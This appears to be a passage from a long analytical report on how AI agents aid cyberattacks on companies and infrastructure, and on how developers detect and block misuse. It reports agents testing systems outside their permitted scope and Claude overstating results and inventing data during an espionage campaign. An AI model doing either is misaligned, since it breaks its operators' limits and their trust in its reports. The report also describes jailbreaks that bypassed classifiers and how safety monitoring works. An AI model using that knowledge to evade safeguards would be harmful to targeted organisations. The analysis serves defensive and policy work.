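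Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and concluded that such a campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. But it also called the attacker's progress inside victims' networks shallow. The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. When a network was well protected, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AI had produced technically accurate plans, but the attacker could not adapt them when the actual network differed from the one described in the plan.

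In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a beginner who breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents and left serious security holes in his own work. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a financially motivated attacker who used several agents together.

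### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, and that the main difference between state and non-state attackers is now intent. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* puts this more strongly, reporting that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

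The conclusion could mean that one person can now do the work of a team, or that an unskilled person can do the work of an expert. The hacktivist's campaign is good evidence that one person can do a team's work, because scouting 42 organisations, breaking into a third of them, sorting the stolen data and building a search service around it would once have taken several people. It is weaker evidence about skill, because Anthropic does not establish what this person could do before using Claude. Somebody who can direct several agents at once and use them to build a working search service may well be a competent programmer. Amazon's attacker and the beginner with 14 victims are better evidence that people with little skill can succeed, at least against poorly protected companies.

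The methods were also mostly familiar. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change is in the cost of labour. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which drew on Anthropic's data, found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. The hacktivist, a partial exception, used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented software flaw against at least four websites. Finding new flaws has traditionally been work for specialists, so this exploit supports Anthropic's claim about skill better than the number of victims does.

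People also still made the important decisions. In the September cases, they chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. People also made the important decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Even a few minutes of a person's work can make a large difference if the person uses them to decide whether to continue.

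Those reviews were necessary because Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which slowed them down, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into only a handful, but nobody can tell how many of the failures were due to false reports and how many to good defences.

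False reports are a nuisance to a spy, who can discard a password that doesn't work. They would be more serious for someone trying to change how a plant runs, because a wrong belief about what a valve is doing could make the attempt fail or cause unintended damage. However, the 2025 campaign used models that are now several generations old. Anthropic's September report does not describe false claims as a major problem for the attackers, but it focuses mainly on what they achieved.

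### Comparisons with and without AI

Experiments can compare people working with and without AI, which the real cases cannot. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned and the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to leading chatbots of the time, and all attempted three practice attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

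The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making every later step easier. The models' safeguards also hindered people with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

RAND soon revised this picture in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had failed the harder tasks even when given eight hours.

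Going from chatbots to agents therefore seems to have mattered much more than going from no AI to chatbots. But Sperisen and colleagues tested agents, not novices using agents, and nobody was defending the practice systems. They point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which such a test doesn't measure.

In a November 2026 experiment described in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair a coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. Only the outer part of the network was open to the internet.

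| Result after eight hours | With an agent (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 people (65%) | 3 people (15%) | No |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

The second row is the best available measurement of depth. The difference is large and appears to come from people and agents working together. On its own, the agent found plenty of weaknesses in the outer network but kept working on a route that led nowhere. When testers worked with it, some told it to try something else. When it told one tester that it had run out of options, the tester asked it to look more widely, and it got into the internal network. Another tester accepted the same kind of report and stopped. An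 attacker's judgement about when to persist may therefore matter more with an agent than without one. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and a stronger model might need less of this help.

Reliability remained a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from testers with an agent, and the totals that Yu and colleagues give imply a rate of about a fifth for testers without AI. The agents more clearly made things worse by straying outside the permitted area, sometimes without being told to. In Monterrey, too, Claude pointed the intruder towards a system they had not asked about.

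None of the 40 testers was a true novice, so the study can't show whether agents replace skill. Competition results suggest that, at least until recently, skilled people benefited more from agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day contest in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. A likely reason, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), is that experts gave the AI detailed technical instructions, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks. RAND's later result, with simple instructions and newer models, suggests that experts' advantage is shrinking on practice targets. It may last longer on real networks, where defenders react and attackers don't know in advance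 that a solution exists.

### Which limits do agents remove?

Before AI agents, attackers of infrastructure lacked labour, technical skill, knowledge of the particular plant, or the wish to cause physical harm. Agents have helped most with the shortage of labour. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 American devices in about three months, apparently without AI agents. The low-skilled attacker that Amazon reported, who was one person or a very small group, compromised more than 600 in under six weeks. The comparison is rough because the devices were different and the second attacker chose whichever ones were easy to compromise.

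Agents have also reduced the need for technical skill, mainly against weakly protected office networks. As far as anyone has shown, they have done least to replace knowledge of the target plant. A model's training data can include much published engineering, but it won't normally cover a particular plant's local details. In all the cases above, the attackers wanted data or access to accounts. That work is much the same at an airline as at a political party, and they learned little from it that would help them run a waterworks.

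Making an attack cheaper does not give anyone a motive to cut off a town's water. Anthropic notes that AI lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the possible payoffs largely unchanged.

AI agents can make people who already have a motive more dangerous by supplying skill, even if the number of such people doesn't grow. The French-speaking hacktivist illustrates how this could happen, because he or she had a political cause and a level of output that Anthropic associates with organised groups. However, the harm was to people's privacy, and there is no sign of interest in infrastructure. The added danger depends on how many people want to disrupt infrastructure and would try to, which none of these studies measures.

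Lower costs can also lead to unintended disruption. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour and one victim in ten pays. A gang then needs ransoms averaging more than $100,000 to make a profit. If agents cut the cost to $1,000, ransoms a little above $10,000 are enough, and a small utility that was unprofitable to attack becomes a reasonable target. Anthropic expects this effect in general, with attackers turning to victims they used to ignore. A small water company attacked in this way might stop its own pumps as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did with its pipeline.

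## What can AI models do in tests on industrial systems?

The best AI models can break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help, and one has completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. In other tests, models have drawn up attack plans for water and power equipment and helped researchers attack a real controller. Most of these tests were easier for the attacker than a real utility would be, and several of the testers sell security products.

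### Attack plans

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a comparison of ten AI models' ability to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of them, a model received information about possible targets and had to construct a complete attack plan to reach a set objective.

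Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers classed as frontier models, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the strongest American open-weight model scored 5.2%. Chance can't explain differences this large. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, and chance would rarely move a score by more than about six percentage points. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or tell whether the three best planners are on sale to the public.

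A model can fail such a test because it cannot work out a plan or because it refuses to try. Sabin's article does not give refusal rates, so the cause of the spread in scores is uncertain. Refusals seem to explain at least part of it, since an open-weight model outscored the three lower-scoring frontier models, which would be odd if the test measured ability alone.

Refusal rates also vary a lot, even between models from one company. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden hacking help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A study of the public versions could therefore easily rank Astra below Sol, even though Astra is more capable. Nobody outside Frenos knows whether either model was among the ten.

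The low scores may also have other causes. A model that does well in general may know little about industrial equipment, and the harness may have suited some models better than others. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the harness was fairly simple and that a more capable one might have raised the scores. Running the same tests with the models' safeguards switched off would largely show whether refusals caused the low scores. If they did, the scores would reflect the developers' restrictions, and someone who got round those restrictions could still use the models' underlying ability.

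The models in this study only had to write a plan. They did not have to carry it out or find the information about the target. The low-skilled attacker that Amazon described had accurate plans from AI but did not get far inside victims' networks. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells security products to the operators its study warns.

### Attacks on real controllers

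Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to another model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller disabled. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that users of such controllers include water utilities.

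Claude had a good deal of help from the researchers, who gave it an attack that already worked on the related controller and had the target device to experiment on. *Claude Didn't "Hack" the PLC — but That's Still the Point* (claudenews, 2026) reports that they also had to steer the work throughout and switch to a different AI model partway through. This anonymous commentary is a weak source, but its account fits the hours and cost that Kovacs reports. It also indicates that the adapted attack worked, and that a later attempt to go further disabled the controller.

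Adapting an attack from one device to a similar one is slow work that few people know how to do. In this test, Claude made it quicker for specialists who could tell when it was going wrong. The test is therefore evidence of what specialists can do with an AI assistant, but only weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

However, models now need less help than they did. Forescout also tests how well AI models find software flaws and write code that exploits them, and Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* compares the results from 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 55% of 50 models failed at basic research into flaws, and 93% failed to develop a working exploit. In 2026, every model completed both research tasks, and half produced a simple exploit on their own. Two tasks are a small sample, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a change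 from most models failing to all of them succeeding.

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor that also sells cyber defence, reported a much faster attack in October. In its tests, leading models broke into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes, according to *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026). The result matters because the models affected equipment rather than only planning an attack. The time is less informative than it looks, since it depends on how well the testers had protected the network and how much they had told the models about it.

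### Whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that does not sell to utilities, tests models on entire attacks. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attack and defence. AISI gives the model tools and an objective, and the model works as an agent without human help until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

| Range | What it simulates | Best published results |
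|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026; a newer version, 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system; 7 steps | The newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs, published in December 2026 |

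AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest range so far. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research, and has nothing to do with power plants despite its name. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

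Earlier ranges contained a route that the designers had left for a model to find, but in Zero Energy a model had to discover one that they did not know about. The model started with a connection to the network but no account, and AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

Both Astra models succeeded every time they finished a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve only about once in twenty tries. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute also said that the results support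 OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite being a strong model by earlier standards. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones. A model can therefore do very well against a weakly defended network and make no progress against a carefully defended one. AISI said that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

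### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public. The range's machines had automated protection, but there were no security staff and no AI system to investigate and respond to alarms. AISI also turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

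*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a setup error in the range let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They could therefore skip a stage that a real attacker might have to complete. The Astra models might well have completed that stage, but the test did not measure whether they could.

The range also differed from most real companies' networks. It was small, used no cloud services, had no employees working on it, and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real networks accumulate. Some of these differences made the attack harder. For example, a forgotten computer with an old password makes an intruder's work easier, and Zero Energy had no such computers.

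AISI said that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy tests only what they can do alone. If human guidance helps stronger models as much as it helped the agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment, AISI's test understates what a person could achieve with such a model.

A second outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, and that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This result and AISI's can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two testers probably used different standards. AISI says Zero Energy followed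 many good practices but had gaps.

### The simulated control system

Of AISI's three ranges, only Cooling Tower simulates industrial equipment. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, used it and The Last Ones to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt brought roughly the same extra progress. The researchers did not see these gains level off, so some failures in such tests may be due to a limited computing budget.

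A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first tested model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates the result to AISI's update of 13 May 2026. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times about 17% of the time.

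Models completed the 32-step company network before the 7-step control system, but the ranges can't establish that industrial equipment was the obstacle. As The Decoder notes, a failed attempt may come from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to keep a long plan going, and the score is the same in either case. An attack on a control system may also begin with ordinary computers, so a model can get stuck before it reaches anything industrial.

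AISI's December report covers only Zero Energy, so it gives no new result for control systems. The Astra models would probably do at least as well there as Claude Mythos Preview did in May, given their lead on company networks, but scores on a company network are no substitute for a test on industrial equipment.

### From February to December

As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, as TechInformed reported. Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had already done and fail to recover from simple errors.

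By April that judgement was already becoming outdated. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the model succeeded in every run on a much harder network.

A modest improvement at each step of an attack can greatly raise the chance of completing it, which helps explain such a jump. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, an agent that succeeds at 95% of individual steps finishes about 19% of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes about 72%. These exact figures do not apply to real agents, which can retry, but the ability to recover from errors also makes each step more likely to succeed in the end.

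The February report also noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Zero Energy was a test, so it does not change that, but it does remove one reason to expect such attacks to fail. The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

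### What separates a test from a disrupted plant

Safeguards are the most direct difference between these tests and commercial use. AISI removed them to test what the models could do, but they are in place for paying customers. OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% on its own set of requests suggests that safeguards stop a lot, but it does not translate into a share of attacks prevented. An attack involves many requests, many of which look like ordinary administration or security work, and it may fail even if the model refuses only some of them.

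The tests provide little evidence of how well AI agents would do against defenders. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to notice something. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved in the other areas that Irregular reported. The strongest models may therefore have improved least at staying hidden. However, Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already survey a network without necessarily triggering alerts.

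How much protection this offers depends on whether anyone is monitoring the system. Many infrastructure operators are short of staff and money, and upgrading their systems can interrupt the service. The lack of defenders in AISI's range may be realistic for a small waterworks with no security team.

Real targets can also be easier than the test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. These models did not need the skill that Zero Energy demands, and attackers do not seem to need it either. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A poorly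 protected utility was therefore already at risk from much weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the new models mainly extend the danger to organisations that had most of the right defences in place.

An attacker who reaches the control system must also know how to use it to damage the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says that this knowledge takes years in the industry to acquire, although the desire to destroy a plant is common. The tests supplied some of that knowledge, since Frenos gave its models information about the targets and Forescout had the controller on hand. No public test has measured whether a model can learn a plant's local details well enough to produce a chosen physical effect.

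The NCSC does not expect the remaining obstacles to last. In November its chief warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. But an attack could fit that description without reaching the control equipment, for example by shutting down a water company's billing system.

Physical consequences are the hardest part of an attack to reproduce in a test. A model that fails on a range can start again on a fresh copy, and a score of 3 in 10 counts only the successes. At a working plant, the seven failures would matter too. Some might be harmless, but others might alert the staff or stop equipment that the attacker didn't mean to stop. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt a service, as Sabin points out. Forescout's specialists broke their own controller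 even though they were working carefully. At a waterworks, the same mistake would leave the operators to run that part of the process by hand, if they could, until someone replaced the controller.

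## How do AI companies detect and block misuse?

AI companies use some safeguards that act on a single request within seconds and others that rely on people reviewing weeks of stored activity. In the companies' own tests, the fast safeguards stop most plainly harmful requests. They have more trouble with requests that a utility's engineer and an intruder might word the same way. Reviewing stored activity can reveal a pattern of misuse, but sometimes only after the attacker has taken the data.

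Anthropic has described the safeguards on its Claude Fable models in detail, so they make a good example. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 still has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

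### Rules and refusals

A usage policy is the set of rules that customers accept when they open an account. In practice, it mainly gives the company grounds for closing an account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts in its study, and misuse has to be detected by other means.

The next obstacle is the model, which developers train to decline harmful requests. It relies on the text it has received, including the conversation and, for an agent, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. An agent may have plenty of clues that something is wrong, such as a draft ransom note in the folder it is working in. But it cannot check whether the user owns the network, and it usually has no record of what the same person did earlier under another name.

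Refusals are also unreliable, as the rocket work in Yemen showed, and newer models don't always refuse more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more willing than Claude Opus 5, a model from a less capable class, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. It refused malicious coding-agent tasks about as often as other recent models did. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the extra safeguards of the public version, so the results come close to measuring what refusal training achieves alone.

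### Classifiers and the weaker model

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs while the model is working. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

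Only some questions about computer security go to the weaker model. In July, Anthropic explained how it wanted the classifiers to treat four types of request.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulating power, water, fuel or transport processes; ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests; security assessments of industrial control systems | Block for now |
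| Low-risk dual use | Surveying publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Installing updates, configuring firewalls, analysing logs, responding to an incident | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic therefore always intends to block sabotage of a waterworks. But the same classifiers also block an engineer who wants to test the security of the waterworks' own controllers. Anthropic said it would block such work until it could better ensure that only known good users had access, which its verification programmes are meant to do.

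Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so the classifiers are more likely to block a harmful request that looks almost safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch.

The early test results were good. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. The model also complied with none of the harmful requests an outside partner sent it, but the partner tested only single requests, and a real attack involves many. Other outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that removes its safeguards across the board. They found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made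 progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks.

Comparing OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra with a partner's finding of no compliance at all doesn't show which company's safeguards are stronger. The testers used different requests, and OpenAI's may well have been harder.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The bypass had led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could do the same. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models.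 A retrained classifier now blocks that bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding work. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block one that nobody has reported.

Rerouting denies an attacker Fable 5's extra ability, but the older model, Opus 4.8, can still do a good deal. Opus 4.8 has its own refusal training, so a rerouted request may still fail. But criminals were already using models of its class.

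By August 2026, Anthropic had found only one case of misuse on its Fable and Mythos models, a case of distillation. This is encouraging, but because of the suspension, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks by the end of August. Anthropic may also have counted requests that went to Opus 4.8 as misuse of Opus. Some attackers probably expected Fable 5 to block them and chose another model from the start, and others may have gone undetected.

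### The engineer and the intruder

An engineer at a water company might ask an agent to list every device on the control network and note which ones run outdated software. Utilities ought to run such checks regularly, but an intruder on the same network might type the same request. The right response depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and the text of the request doesn't show either. Anthropic acknowledges that in security testing generally, context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones.

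Agents make misuse harder to detect because one job may involve hundreds of requests to open a file, list user accounts or copy a database. Viewed one at a time, the requests used to steal data can look much like those used to back it up.

Guru and colleagues found that the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 received the highest possible risk score, even though the attackers used about as many kinds of technique as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Unlike those accounts, the attackers had Claude link the steps into one operation and carry out most of it on its own. In June, Anthropic was developing ways to detect such multi-step patterns, in addition to the classifiers that block individual requests.

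Anthropic has also changed what it blocks. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code. The argument for allowing this is that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about the flaws. That is plausible for software whose owner can install a fix within days, but less convincing for a pumping station that has to stop its pumps to update, since an attacker can use the flaw until the update is done.

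Customers also wanted fewer interventions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. With Fable 5.1, some users could expect about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. More accurate classifiers and more permissive rules both seem to have contributed to the drop. The system card reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

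### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when nearly all users are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company handles a million sessions a day and 100 of them are attempts at serious hacking. The company can choose between three settings for its classifier.

| Invented setting | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Harmful share of all blocked sessions |
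|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: blocks 99% of harmful and 5% of harmless sessions | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | About 1 in 506 |
| Medium: blocks 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless sessions | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | About 1 in 106 |
| Lenient: blocks 80% of harmful and 0.1% of harmless sessions | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 14 |

Most sessions blocked under the strict setting are false alarms because 5% of 999,900 harmless sessions is far more than 99% of 100 malicious ones. If a person spent five minutes checking each blocked session, the strict setting would need more than 500 reviewers working eight hours a day. The lenient setting would need only about a dozen, but it would let through 20 attackers a day instead of one.

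A company with numbers like these has to automate most of its blocking and have investigators review only a small part of what the automated systems flag. Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model. The company can therefore make the classifier stricter than it could if every alarm ended in a refusal.

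Anthropic launched Fable 5 with blocks on almost all biology requests, which went further than any of the invented settings, because it thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and it wanted to release the model for other work. It later cut these interventions by about 85%. Anthropic never put such a broad block on hacking-related requests. Doing so would have shut out much routine computer maintenance.

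Fable 5's launch figure can't go straight into the table because the "fewer than 5% of sessions" that went to Opus 4.8 include correct blocks as well as false alarms, and cover biology as well as hacking. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but this result covers the model's own refusals, which are separate from the classifiers. A company can measure misses on test requests it knows to be harmful, but it can't count the real attacks it failed to notice.

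### Stored logs

Logs let a company examine many requests together, which can reveal an attack even when each step looks ordinary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitoring system has a 5% chance of flagging each request in an attack. If the attack takes 100 requests and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A harmless task of the same length, with a 0.1% chance per request, would produce at least one flag about 10% of the time, so one flag alone proves little. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, because an attack that resembles maintenance in one request will often resemble it in the next.

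Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, on every platform that offers them. The rule mainly affects business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic introduced the rule because some campaigns, such as espionage or extortion, can be detected only by looking across many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days, except for exchanges that its systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. It can hold flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

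Some organisations can now use Fable without this retention, under a newer arrangement that Anthropic says still allows it to police malicious use. The 30-day rule also doesn't apply to Anthropic's less capable models, where the company has found nearly all the misuse, so business customers who had negotiated zero retention for those models still have it. Individual subscribers never had that option, so a criminal with an ordinary subscription leaves a record whichever model they use.

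### Investigations, bans and warnings

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations stored under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags something, and every access goes into a log they cannot alter. These limits protect customers' secrets, but they also make investigators dependent on the automated systems. If no system flags an attack, people at Anthropic may never look at it unless a victim or a security company alerts them.

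AI companies don't routinely publish how long they take to detect misuse, so individual cases have to serve as a guide. The French-speaking hacktivist's operation lasted a month. Anthropic reports that one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen API key for about three weeks. These periods may not exactly match the time to detection, since attackers also stop or change accounts for their own reasons. But they are much longer than the three hours in which another affiliate took full control of a victim's cloud systems. Refusals and classifiers are the only layers likely to act in time against an attack that fast.

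Once investigators are confident, they can ban the account. A ban may delay the attacker, but they can try to return under another name or with somebody else's key. The attacker also keeps anything the model has already produced, such as the Yemeni cell's simulation toolkit.

AI companies can also use logs to identify an attacker's targets, which may help a utility more than the ban does. After detecting the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. In the cases it reported this September, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so it decided for itself when to warn others. In June it had promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

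Anthropic has a separate plan for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. It would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it was setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. The countermeasures would change how the model responded to later requests, but they couldn't reverse a command that an agent had already sent to a substation. The grid's operator would have to do that, and unless Anthropic contacted the operator directly, the warning would first have to go through a government agency.

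## Who may use the models with the strongest hacking abilities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let only vetted customers use their strongest hacking models with most of the blocks removed. The public gets models of similar ability that refuse most advanced security work. This arrangement, known as trusted access, gives defenders better tools than most attackers have, as long as the companies pick the right customers and nobody else gets into those customers' accounts.

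### From the request to the person

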